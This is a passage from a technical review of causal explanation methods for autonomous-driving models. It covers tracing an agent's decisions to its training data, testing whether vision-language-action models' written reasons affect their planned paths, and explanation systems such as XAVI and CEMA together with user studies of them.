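Some of the drop from 33 to 0 may come simply from removing so many updates. The bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in that stage, and Irfan and colleagues didn't remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison. In the other three stages, which had simpler tasks, the three versions did about equally well.

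They also traced individual decisions to training experiences. In one case, the agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead, preferring this action by 6.14 points. In training episode 435, accelerating straight ahead in the same situation had taken the car off the road. Without that experience, the agent preferred to accelerate by 1.49 points. When only the penalty was removed, it still preferred to brake, by 0.48 points.

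For 46 of 47 such decisions, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences made the agent choose the action that had preceded a failure. The median group contained one experience. This is unusually specific evidence about where a decision came from, though small groups may have been enough partly because many of the agent's choices were close to ties. Removing ordinary experiences of the alternative action also changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which the log contained any, so bad experiences were not always the only cause.

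### Why this is harder for neural networks

Replay is practical for this agent because each update changes one number in a table, by simple arithmetic. In a neural network, each update usually changes a large share of the parameters, which alters the effect of every later update. Finding the exact effect of leaving out one recording therefore requires retraining the network.

Gagvani and colleagues trained their small planner on 250,000 samples for ten epochs on four GPUs. If one training run took ten hours, retraining without each sample in turn would take 285 years. Each test might also need several runs, since Jost and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data can differ considerably. Removing whole groups of recordings is more realistic. Leaving out each of 20 groups would take 20 runs, but it would trace a behavior only to a group, such as drives in the rain, and not to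 a single recording, such as episode 435.

Researchers can also use the network's gradients to estimate a training sample's effect without retraining. Irfan and colleagues suggest checking such estimates against their own exact results. This would be a useful first test, but an estimation method that works for a table could still fail for a large network.

Replaying a fixed log also leaves out part of the effect, because an agent that had never left the road in episode 435 would have driven differently afterwards and recorded different experiences. The coherence problem therefore applies to training data as well as to street scenes. It doesn't arise for a planner that only imitates recorded human drivers, because their driving didn't depend on what the planner had learned.

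## Testing whether a model's stated reasons affect its driving

The features inside a driving model have no names, but a VLA also writes reasons for its driving in ordinary language. Before it outputs a path, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 may write "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". NVIDIA calls this text the chain of causation, and its *LLM Info* (2026) presents it as a human-readable causal explanation.

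Such a sentence can be right in two ways. It may help to produce the path, so that different words would send the car somewhere else. Or it may only describe the reason correctly, much as a speedometer shows the speed without affecting it. If $I$ is the images, $R$ the written reasons and $Y$ the path, the possible causal links are

$$I \to R, \qquad R \to Y, \qquad I \to Y$$

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons $R$ affect its planned path $Y$ by editing the reasons while keeping the images fixed. They can also edit the images and have the model generate new reasons and a new path, which shows whether both respond to the same change.

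### Editing the text

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues ran both tests on VLAs that connect text to driving in different ways.

- AutoVLA writes several steps of reasoning, then picks short movements one after another from a fixed set. Each choice takes the text into account.
- Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write a single sentence, which can affect the path through the action expert.
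- ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, then passes its planner an internal vector instead of the text itself.

They left out OmniDrive because its planner doesn't receive the written reasoning at all, so its design already answers the question.

For each scene, researchers saved the text the model had written, edited it, and had the model plan again from the edited text with the same images, motion history and random seed. They used five edits.

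| Edit | What replaces the original text |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Filler | Meaningless symbols of the same length |
| Swap | A decision taken from another scene |
| Mistake | A different decision written by a language model, such as "nudge left" for "nudge right" |
| Negate | A fixed sentence denying the decision, such as that there is no need to stop |

Any rewording might move the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also tried a paraphrase of each text and subtracted its effect:

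$$\Delta = \text{ADE}(Y_{\text{edit}}, Y) - \text{ADE}(Y_{\text{paraphrase}}, Y)$$

This serves the same purpose as a control edit for images, but it subtracts distances rather than plans, which can understate an effect. The same problem can arise with rendered scenes.

To compare models, they divided each effect by how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The largest effect for Alpamayo-1.5 came from the "mistake" edit, which moved the path 0.639 m further than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 m, so the relative effect was 0.639/3.28, or 19.5%. The table gives the other results in the same form. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA collection.

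| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

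Missing or meaningless text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than a changed decision did. This may be only because neither model was trained on empty or garbled text. With Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the sentence had almost no more effect than rewording it, but all three ways of changing the decision moved the path. The images and motion history seem to be enough for Alpamayo-1.5 to produce its usual plan, though a contradictory sentence can still change that plan.

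Alpamayo-1.5 responds more strongly to text than the older Alpamayo model, but comparing the two can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good outputs. Manalu and colleagues treat this added training as the only difference between the models, but NVIDIA (2026) lists other changes in Alpamayo-1.5, including a newer language model at its core. NVIDIA has since released a much larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which was not among the four tested.

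The 19.5% doesn't measure the text's share of the decision, because blanking the cameras hides the entire road, while even following "nudge right" perfectly might move the car by only a metre. The ADE also ignores direction, so a car that slowed down in response to "nudge left" would count as having reacted.

### Why a small response can be correct

*CausalDriveBench* found that models' answers about causes were uncorrelated with their driving. It also inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene, and the paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either images or its motion history. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is decorative. But a model should resist a sentence telling it to steer left when its images show a truck there, because the images are usually better evidence than the text.

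Changing a model's stated reasons may have little effect on its plan even if the model uses them, because the images alone may be enough to produce the same plan. The text is more likely to affect the plan when the images leave several good options open, such as waiting behind a parked lorry or pulling out around it. In these scenes, a model that uses its written decision should follow it. If changing the text still had little effect, that would be much stronger evidence that the text has no influence. An average over hundreds of scenes can't provide this evidence, because most of the scenes have one obvious right action.

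### Removing the object that the text mentions

Editing the images avoids the conflict, because the model can write a new sentence that fits the new scene. Manalu and colleagues did this for AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models on PhysicalAI-AV. They found that most DriveLM scenes had no single removable object that the model could name in its text.

1. Software extracts the important object from the model's text and checks that it is one physical thing that could be removed.
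2. A detector finds the object in each camera that shows it, and further software outlines it and follows it from frame to frame.
3. People check the outlines and correct them.
4. An image editor erases the object from every frame.
5. People inspect the results and discard any scene in which the object, a telltale trace of it or an obvious flaw remains.
6. The model writes and plans again, with its motion history unchanged.

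To choose the editor, they had five people rate 100 samples from three candidates on a scale of 1 to 5. The raters scored realism, how well the editor had removed the object, whether its shadows and reflections were gone too, and whether the rest of the image was intact. ObjectClear had the highest average, 4.61, against 3.65 for RORem and 3.40 for DiffuEraser. Its advantage is that it can also erase effects outside the object's outline, such as shadows and glare. Some edits still failed, including a discarded example in which a vehicle had disappeared but the red glow of its tail lights was still visible.

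None of the questions specifically covered whether the edited frames were consistent across cameras or over time. ObjectClear edits each image separately, so inconsistencies between images are its most likely errors. The checks are still unusually careful, and they left 157 object removals for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

In their new text, the models never treated the removed object as still present, which is good evidence that their text depends on what their cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path hardly changed.

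Manalu and colleagues inspected every case by hand and found paths that failed to follow the text, but they don't report how many. Some of these mismatches may come from the motion history, which still contains the car's earlier reaction to the erased object.

### Stated and driven direction

They did count mismatches in the unedited scenes. For every scene in which the model wrote that it would move left or right, they checked whether the path ended to the left or right of the car's starting line.

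| Model and dataset | Path ends on the stated side | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

For the Alpamayo models, the text predicts the side about as well as a coin toss would. Manalu and colleagues count the other 84 Alpamayo-1.5 scenes as contradictions, but many may not be, because the road itself bends.

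On a bend with radius $r$, a car that simply stays in its lane for a distance $s$ ends up to one side of its original heading by about

$$y \approx \frac{s^2}{2r}$$

The Alpamayo models plan 6.4 seconds ahead. At 10 m/s, the car covers 64 m in that time, and on a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 m it ends up about 4.1 m to the left. If it also nudges 1 m to the right to pass a truck, it still ends up about 3.1 m to the left, so the test records a contradiction even though the car did what the text described.

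Nudges are also brief, since *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge as a temporary offset within the lane, or a short crossing of the lane line followed by a return. If the car has already passed the truck and moved back, its path ends in the middle of the lane, so the endpoint doesn't show the nudge. If most of the stated directions referred to nudges, we would expect roughly the 46% and 49% in the table even from a model that did what it wrote.

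AutoVLA's gap of 7.06 m suggests that many of its stated directions were turns at junctions, which are easy to detect from a path's endpoint. However, AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. Its high score therefore isn't evidence that the text steers the car. This common cause would explain why AutoVLA's text and path nearly always agree even though changing its stated decision moves the path so little.

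Bends in the road can't explain every mismatch between the stated direction and the path. In the scene with the erased truck, the stated direction switched from right to left after the edit, but the road and the path didn't change. A fair count of mismatches would also keep the road the same. For each scene, researchers could compare the model's path after "nudge right" with its path after "nudge left". The bend affects both paths equally, so any difference between them comes from the words.

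### Training with and without written reasons

Another approach is to train one model to write reasons and another to plan without them. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) used about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons for training from a detailed description of each scene and the path the human driver then took. The table shows the scores of models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B over three seconds of driving. In the closed-loop test, the other road users don't react to the car.

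| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, written reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, motion and route | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasons only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasons or the images made no difference to the plan, but leaving out the car's motion and route made it far worse. A second model family, LLaVA, showed the same pattern. Song and colleagues propose that the written reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan.

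This comparison alone can't establish that, since a model that writes reasons might use them even if another model drives equally well without them. Song and colleagues also edited the text of a trained model, replacing its stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene. Its scores barely moved, from 92.56 to 92.39 and from 92.38 to 92.17, so the text was not a cause of the path in these models. In another test, they mirrored the car's past sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the planned direction reversed while the text still gave correct reasons for the original direction, so it was not an accurate account of the path either.

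They also measured the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input while writing the path. In the final layer, 27% went to the motion and route, 19% to the written reasons and under 2% to the images. They describe reasoning and planning as almost entirely disconnected, but 19% isn't negligible, and in the middle layers the reasons received more attention than the motion and route did. Attention is a poor guide to influence, so the test that edited the decision is better evidence.

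The main limit is the three-second horizon. Over that time, a car mostly carries on as before, and a model given the car's motion can predict the path to within about 0.3 m on average. Reasons can help more over longer periods and in harder scenes, and NVIDIA's results fit this. *Alpamayo-R1* compares models of the same size with and without written reasons, scoring the best of six predicted paths. On ordinary scenes, the reasons reduced the error by 3% at three seconds and 5% at six seconds. On difficult scenes, the reductions were 8% and 13%. In simulations of difficult scenes, the car left the road in 17% of scenes without reasons and 11% with them.

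So written reasons can improve planning, but these figures don't show how. Training a model to write about trucks may help it detect them, which would improve its path even if the written reasons had no effect during driving.

### Counterfactual reasoning in the training data

Some developers add counterfactual reasoning to the training text, hoping that models will learn what causes accidents. Oh and Lee tested this in November 2026 with their set of accident videos. They trained five small image-and-text models to choose whether to stop, slow down or keep the same speed. One version of each model wrote what change would have prevented the accident before making its decision, and the other went straight from describing the scene to the decision.

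The counterfactual text made the models more cautious. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% in scenes where the car should stop, and fell from 59.3% to 45.1% where it should keep its speed. The shift persisted after reinforcement learning. On videos of normal driving, the version with counterfactual text chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases, compared with 25% for the version without it. This looks more like a general preference for braking than better judgement of danger.

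To test whether the models had identified the causes of accidents, Oh and Lee masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause was masked, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision about equally often in all three conditions. With counterfactual text, it did so in 52% of cases when the cause was masked, 55% when the irrelevant object was masked and 52% when the background was masked. Without that text, it did so in 46% of cases in each condition.

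These results provide no evidence that the models identified the cause. But a model that changes its decision half the time when a patch of background is masked may be reacting to the mask itself, and such a strong reaction could hide a weaker one to the missing object. Removing objects realistically, as Manalu and colleagues did, would be a better test.

The shift towards caution can also make a model look better on a benchmark. Oh and Lee compared versions of OmniDrive trained with and without counterfactual text. The version trained with it moved at least 0.3 m sideways in 3.1% of scenes, compared with 8.9% for the version trained without it. In scenes where the human driver moved sideways, the figures were 6.0% and 17.9%. Most recorded driving is straight, so a model that rarely moves sideways can have a low average error and still fail to go around a parked lorry. The study covers small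 open models, and Oh and Lee warn that specialised driving models such as Alpamayo may behave differently.

### Rewarding text that matches the path

Song and colleagues tried reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and the right answer format. The reward didn't compare the text with the path, so it's not surprising that the training failed to connect them.

NVIDIA's training compares a model's stated reasons with its driving. To write each "chain of causation", annotators or a language model first note what influenced the driver, using only the two seconds of video before the decision so that the text can't cite events that hadn't happened yet. They then pick the decision from a fixed list and write a sentence linking the two. During reinforcement learning, another model grades the text, and software converts the planned path into basic movements such as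 "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". If these match the behaviour described in the text, both along the road and sideways, the driving model gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports the effect on a small version of the model.

| Training | Grade of the text (0 to 5) | Text matches path | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m |
| Rewarding good text | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m |
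| Rewarding good text and a match | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m |

Judging explanations by how good they sound can be misleading. In the middle row, the text became much better while its connection to the driving became worse.

Rewarding a match between the sentence and the path fixes this, but a model can get that reward either by using the sentence to plan the path or by learning to write a sentence that fits the path it would have planned anyway. Both produce a match of 85%, and only editing the text can distinguish them.

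No developer of the four models appears to have answered the October study directly. The closest work came three months earlier, from a group that includes a researcher at NVIDIA. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a match between text and path is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. An annotator compared Alpamayo's text before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The paths often improved even where the text hadn't changed or didn't fit the scene. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* credits reinforcement learning with improving reasoning, path accuracy and alignment in Alpamayo-1.5, but the annotator's comparison suggests that reasoning and path accuracy needn't improve together.

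Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check five links in each answer, including whether the description fits the images, whether the stated decision follows from the justification, and whether the path matches the decision. They used the critic's verdicts as a reward to train a planner. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of this planner's answers, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for giving the same reasons as an expert. Its path error was about 4% higher than with the accuracy reward alone. The team used Google's Gemini both to label the critic's training data and to judge the final answers, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases.

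Foutter's team also used AI to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio gave an appropriate reason and a matching path in 7.6% of them, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, a small difference that the team describes as a 1.6-fold improvement. More importantly, every model failed in over 90% of the scenes, though none had seen AI-generated images in training.

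### Correcting the decision before planning

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, give the text a more specific job. Their model, developed mainly at NVIDIA, first writes a timetable of actions for the next 6.4 seconds, such as keeping its speed and then slowing down. It can then write a paragraph about what would go wrong with this plan, revise the timetable and output a path. (Despite the model's name, this is a question about an intervention.)

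The training examples came from running an earlier version of the model twice on each scene, once with its own timetable and once with the correct one, which software had derived from the human driver's path. Where the correct timetable led to a better path, a larger model wrote an explanation of what was wrong with the earlier model's timetable.

The second of these runs is also an intervention on the text. The table shows its result alongside those of several versions of the finished model. Each model proposed six paths per scene.

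| Version | Error of the best path | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, own timetable | 0.841 m | 1.62 m |
| Earlier model, correct timetable | 0.483 m | 1.00 m |
| Further training on the selected scenes, without explanations | 0.791 m | 1.50 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, writes when it chooses | 0.765 m | 1.56 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, never writes | 0.790 m | 1.49 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, always writes | 0.932 m | 2.11 m |

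Replacing the timetable with the correct one nearly halved the error, so the path depends on the timetable. This is the best evidence so far that text can guide a driving model. But the correct timetable contains information about the future that a real car wouldn't have, so the model couldn't achieve this accuracy on the road.

The written self-criticism contributes much less. Most of the improvement over the earlier model came from further training on the selected scenes, which works almost as well without any explanations. Allowing the finished model to write reduced the error of its best path by 3% but increased its average error by 5%. When writing was optional, the model wrote a criticism in only 15% of scenes, mostly difficult ones. Forcing it to write one in every scene made both its timetables and its paths worse, which is further evidence that the text affects the path.

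Peng and colleagues report that the full method reduced path error by up to 17.6% and collisions by 20.5% compared with a model that outputs only a path. Judging by the table, most of the reduction in path error came from the timetable and the choice of training scenes.

### Stated decisions and stated reasons

There is therefore a reasonable case for written text in some models. If a car's path follows its written timetable, a safety system could check the timetable before the car moves, and an engineer could correct it and see what changes. For this to work, the text only needs to determine what the car does, and the images can still determine exactly where it drives. Foutter and colleagues' definition of full faithfulness, which allows the images to affect the path only through the text, is stricter than necessary here, since no short sentence could tell a car exactly where the kerb is.

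However, this evidence is about stated *decisions*. The "mistake" edit replaces "nudge right" with "nudge left", and the correct timetable contains only actions. Neither experiment tests the words after "due to", which people would read as the explanation.

If a model writes "Nudge right due to the stopped truck", the words "due to the stopped truck" can't have influenced the written decision, because the model writes from left to right and had already written "nudge right". The truck itself may still have been the reason, if the model detected it and responded to it internally before writing anything. In that case, the words only describe the cause.

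An engineer would therefore learn little about whether the reason is true by changing "truck" to "cyclist" in the text. Removing the truck from the images is a better test. Suppose the car then stays in the middle of its lane, but still nudges right when the engineer removes a parked car instead. In that case the truck was the reason, even if editing the sentence never changes the path.

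## Turning interventions into explanations for engineers, investigators and passengers

Removing a stopped truck from a VLA's input images lets an engineer compare the paths the model plans with and without the truck, which may be enough to find a fault. A passenger would rather have a sentence such as "The car moved over to get past the truck". Writing that sentence takes several more decisions, and any of them can make the explanation wrong even when the result it is based on is correct.

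### What each user needs

In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out that developers, expert users and lay users want explanations for different reasons. Developers need to check a system before release, while lay users need to know whether to trust it. Crash investigators and regulators also need explanations of self-driving cars, for reasons of their own.

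An engineer looking for a fault needs a test that runs on many scenes and gives the same result when repeated. If deleting the car ahead leaves the plan unchanged in 40 of 1,000 scenes, the engineer can inspect those 40 and tolerate some false alarms. Interventions suit this work best because the engineer mostly compares a model with itself.

An investigator needs to explain one recorded event. The first rerun of the driving system should reproduce the plan the car logged, which requires the exact software version and the same input and random noise. Explaining the crash as well as the plan also requires a model of the other drivers.

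A regulator needs evidence that holds across conditions. If a model responds correctly in all of 3,000 randomly chosen scenes, the regulator can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.1% of scenes of that kind. But tests in 3,000 sunny scenes provide little evidence about how the model performs in snow, and the developer has to repeat the test after retraining the model.

A **passenger** needs a short, true sentence within a few seconds. Passengers can't inspect the two plans, so they're the least able to notice when the sentence is wrong.

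### From two plans to one sentence

Explaining a car's action starts with deciding which alternative the person asking has in mind. Suppose a passenger asks why the car stopped behind a broken-down van while a cyclist occupied the next lane. The van explains why the car stopped instead of driving on, and the cyclist explains why it stopped instead of changing lanes.

Deletion tests can distinguish these answers. Deleting the van makes the car drive on, while deleting the cyclist makes it change lanes. The ADE alone isn't enough to distinguish them, so software first has to classify each new plan as a manoeuvre and check whether it is the one the passenger asked about.

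Whoever writes the explanation must then choose which causes to mention. The van, the cyclist, the lane markings and the car's speed may all affect the plan, but few people want to hear about all of them. The psychologists Quillien and Lucas propose that people imagine many ways an event could have gone, most of them close to what happened, and pick the factor that varies most closely with the outcome across these possibilities. This would explain why people mention a van that has just broken down rather than the width of the road.

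An explanation should be no more certain than the test behind it. If it depends on what a simulated driver would have done, it needs a "probably". If a car stopped for a broken-down van and the engineer's only test was to delete the van, the explanation can say "because of the van" but not "because the car recognised that the van had broken down", since the car might have stopped for any vehicle in that position.

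### XAVI

A group at the University of Edinburgh has automated most of these steps. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) introduced XAVI, which explains the decisions of a planner called IGP2.

IGP2, which is not a neural driving model, infers where each nearby vehicle is heading, then simulates sequences of manoeuvres, such as continuing or changing lanes. It scores each simulated drive for travel time, comfort and collisions, and picks the best sequence. XAVI turns the record of this search into a Bayesian network, a graph that shows how the probability of each variable depends on others.

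In one scenario, a car cuts in front of the ego vehicle and slows down to turn right. The ego vehicle moves to the left lane, and a passenger asks why it didn't go straight. XAVI compares the average scores of the two manoeuvres:

$$\Delta R = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \omega_F] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \omega_{CF}]$$

Here $\omega_F$ is the chosen manoeuvre, $\omega_{CF}$ the alternative and $R$ the list of scores. The score that differs most becomes the effect in the sentence. To find the cause, XAVI calculates, for each path another vehicle might take, how much the planner's choice of manoeuvre would shift if that path were certain. It ranks the path with the smallest shift first because that path best fits what the planner did.

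A fixed template then produces the answer that going straight would probably have taken longer because the other car was likely to move into the right lane and then turn off.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested XAVI in two simulated scenarios, with ten random starting arrangements for each, but didn't test it on people. Its explanations captured some of the causes that IGP2's designers had given. The explanations also showed that going straight could cause a collision if the two cars started close together, which the designers hadn't mentioned.

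In the second scenario, the ego vehicle needs to turn right at a junction where another car is waiting to turn left. One of XAVI's explanations is that the ego vehicle wouldn't have reached its goal by going straight because the other car was likely to turn left. Both parts are true, but the other car wasn't the cause, as Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge. The ego vehicle would have missed its goal because the goal was to the right. XAVI's template joins an effect to a cause without testing whether one produced the other. Deleting the other car and simulating the straight route again would have exposed the mistake.

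XAVI also can't measure the influence of a vehicle for which IGP2 predicts only one path. It has no other path to compare, so it gives the vehicle a score of zero, even if that vehicle is the only reason for the manoeuvre. Gyevnar and colleagues say that replanning with each vehicle removed would be more robust, but might take a lot of computation.

### CEMA

Their next system, CEMA, simulates new futures instead of relying on the planner's search record (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*).

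1. Go back to a moment before the manoeuvre in question.
2. Simulate 100 ways the scene could have continued.
3. Record whether the ego vehicle made the manoeuvre in each one.
4. Compare the futures with and without it.
5. Pass the highest-ranked causes to software that writes a grammatical sentence.

The simulations need some variety, since a driver who always does the same thing can't be compared with one who does something else. CEMA therefore raises the probability of unlikely behaviour:

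$$\phi_i = \frac{\theta_i + \alpha}{1 + d\alpha}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the original probability of option $i$, $d$ is the number of options and $\alpha$ is the amount of smoothing, set to 0.1. If IGP2 is certain which of two goals a driver has, the other goal still appears in about 8% of simulated futures. This helps to find causes, but the simulated frequencies are no longer the planner's estimates, so an explanation shouldn't present them as the planner's estimates.

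CEMA identifies two kinds of cause. A purpose is what the manoeuvre achieves, such as reaching the destination sooner. CEMA finds it by subtracting the average scores in futures without the manoeuvre from the averages in futures with it. A mechanism is something another vehicle does. CEMA finds mechanisms with logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights each feature by how well it predicts the manoeuvre.

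Suppose the car ahead slows down in 60 of the 100 futures. If the ego vehicle changes lanes in 54 of those 60 and in only 4 of the other 40, the slowdown gets a large weight. If a car behind speeds up equally often whether or not the ego vehicle changes lanes, its speeding up gets a weight near zero.

CEMA's first explanation for the lane change that XAVI also explained was that changing lanes would reduce the time to the goal. Its answer to a follow-up "why" question was that the car ahead was slower, and its answer to the next was that this car would slow down and turn right. CEMA's answers agreed with the designers' explanations in all four scenarios tested. It still identified the most important causes in a version of the lane-change scenario with 20 vehicles and 180 features.

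However, the weights measure correlation, and some features may be effects of the manoeuvre. One feature is whether another vehicle is slower than the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle speeds up after changing lanes, the other vehicle becomes the slower one, so the feature can predict the lane change without having caused it. Calling it a cause would be the same mistake as treating the brake indicator as a reason to brake. CEMA partly avoids this mistake by analysing the time before the manoeuvre separately from the time during and after it. A direct check would be to set the other vehicle's speed to different values and let the ego vehicle plan again.

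CEMA also poses a problem for investigators because, like CounterScene, it ignores what the other drivers went on to do in the recording. It therefore shows what tends to lead to such a manoeuvre, which may differ from what led to it on this occasion.

### Explaining a neural planner

A neural planner that maps images to a path lacks IGP2's named manoeuvres, explicit goals and separate scores for time and comfort. To use CEMA's method on such a planner, engineers would need a simulator that can produce suitable sensor data for every future it simulates, and software that recognises manoeuvres in the planned paths. They could then look for mechanisms as they would with IGP2.

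Explaining a maneuver by its purpose is much harder. Engineers could calculate from the simulations that changing lanes saves four seconds, but a model trained to imitate people never calculated that saving. It may change lanes whenever it detects brake lights, and arriving sooner may be a side effect. Engineers could test this by making the left lane just as slow, so that changing lanes saves no time. If the model still changes lanes, "to save time" was the wrong explanation. If it stays in its lane, the explanation gains support, though the model may only be reacting to traffic on the left.

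In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), Gyevnar, Lucas and colleagues let a language model choose the interventions. In their system, AXIS, the language model can use a simulator to add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently, or check what a vehicle was doing at a given time. After receiving the results, it can send another query, for up to ten rounds, before writing an explanation. In principle, AXIS works for any trained driving model that can run in a simulator, but the vehicles in the tests used search-based planners like IGP2.

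Gyevnar and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios, and a sixth model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations. For all five models, it rated the explanations from AXIS as more correct than those the same model wrote without the simulator. But AXIS had an advantage over a single attempt, because its reported scores come from the best round for each question, chosen partly by the correctness rating.

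They also asked Claude 3.5 to pick the vehicle's next action from four options. It was right 53% of the time with no explanation, and between 45% and 73% of the time with explanations from AXIS, depending on which language model had written them. Accuracy was at least 10 percentage points higher with explanations from two of the five models, about the same with one and lower with two. The standard errors are about 10 points, so this is weak evidence that the explanations help with prediction. Because the test used a language model, it provides no evidence about human readers.

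### What people think of the explanations

The largest of the Edinburgh group's human studies compares explanations based on purposes, mechanisms and counterfactuals. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short overhead animations of a blue car. The participants described what the car did, explained how this served its goal, explained how the situation had influenced it, and suggested changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated 986 of these texts, excluding the plain descriptions, for how detailed, complete and satisfying they were.

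The raters preferred explanations that gave purposes or mechanisms to counterfactual ones. The differences were small (0.09 for purposes and 0.10 for mechanisms) but statistically clear, and they remained after the researchers controlled for the length of the explanation. The best predictor of a high rating was how much the rater thought the explanation dealt with the car's goals. Since the same people gave both ratings, some of that link may come from a general liking for certain explanations. Telling half of the writers that the car drove itself made no difference to the ratings.

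These results concern how explanations are worded, so they don't count against using interventions to find causes. An engineer can find a cause by deleting the pedestrians from the scene and then write "The car stopped because people were crossing", without using an "if" sentence. The task also put counterfactuals at a disadvantage, because their writers were asked how to change the scene, while the raters judged how well the text explained what the car did.

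Earlier research on simpler systems found the opposite preference. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne with software that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People found a counterfactual such as "if the person had drunk 3 units" more satisfying than a statement that 5 units had put them over the limit. Counterfactuals also helped people more in predicting what such systems would do. These results make sense for a decision based on a single threshold, but a driving decision rarely depends on one number.

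In the CEMA study, 200 people each rated a mixture of CEMA's machine-written explanations and the best ones written by ordinary people, on a scale of 1 to 5. Participants rated CEMA's explanations an estimated 0.22 points higher when they weren't told which ones were CEMA's, and there was no clear difference when they were told.

Half of the participants answered questions about trust before reading any explanations, and the other half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. This group had read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the comparison doesn't show that CEMA caused the difference. People who gave CEMA higher ratings also reported more trust, but they may have trusted self-driving cars to begin with.

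Agreement that self-driving cars are predictable rose from 3.10 to 3.33, more than for any other statement. But respondents never had to predict what a car would do, so their increased confidence could be unfounded.

*What's Happening* (2025) surveyed 30 people and found that 21 felt uneasy when they couldn't understand what a self-driving car was doing, and 27 believed that explanations would greatly increase their trust. These answers show that people want explanations, but their predictions about their own trust are little evidence of whether explanations would help them understand the car better.

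More trust is good only if the car is trustworthy. A passenger who reads fluent explanations from a car that sometimes misses red lights may be worse off than one who stays nervous. A better study would ask people to predict the car's behaviour in new scenes, including some where it fails. The OCTET study by Zemni and colleagues came closest to this. Its altered images helped people predict a classifier's decisions, but the classifier didn't drive. None of the Edinburgh group's studies measured whether people got better at predicting the car.

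### Computing time and human work

The table gives the estimated planning time for a typical task for each user, assuming Autoware's 160 ms per plan. It leaves out the time needed to simulate traffic or render images, which can be much longer.

| User | Example of a task | Planning time | Main human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Delete each of 30 objects in 1,000 scenes | 83 minutes | Inspecting surprising pairs of plans |
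| Investigator | Simulate 100 futures of one event, with 10 plans in each | 2.7 minutes | Rebuilding the scene and checking the edits |
| Regulator | Compare 3,000 scenes with and without one change | 16 minutes | Choosing the scenes and deciding what counts as correct |
| Passenger | Delete each of 30 objects in one scene | 5 seconds | Writing and testing the sentences in advance |

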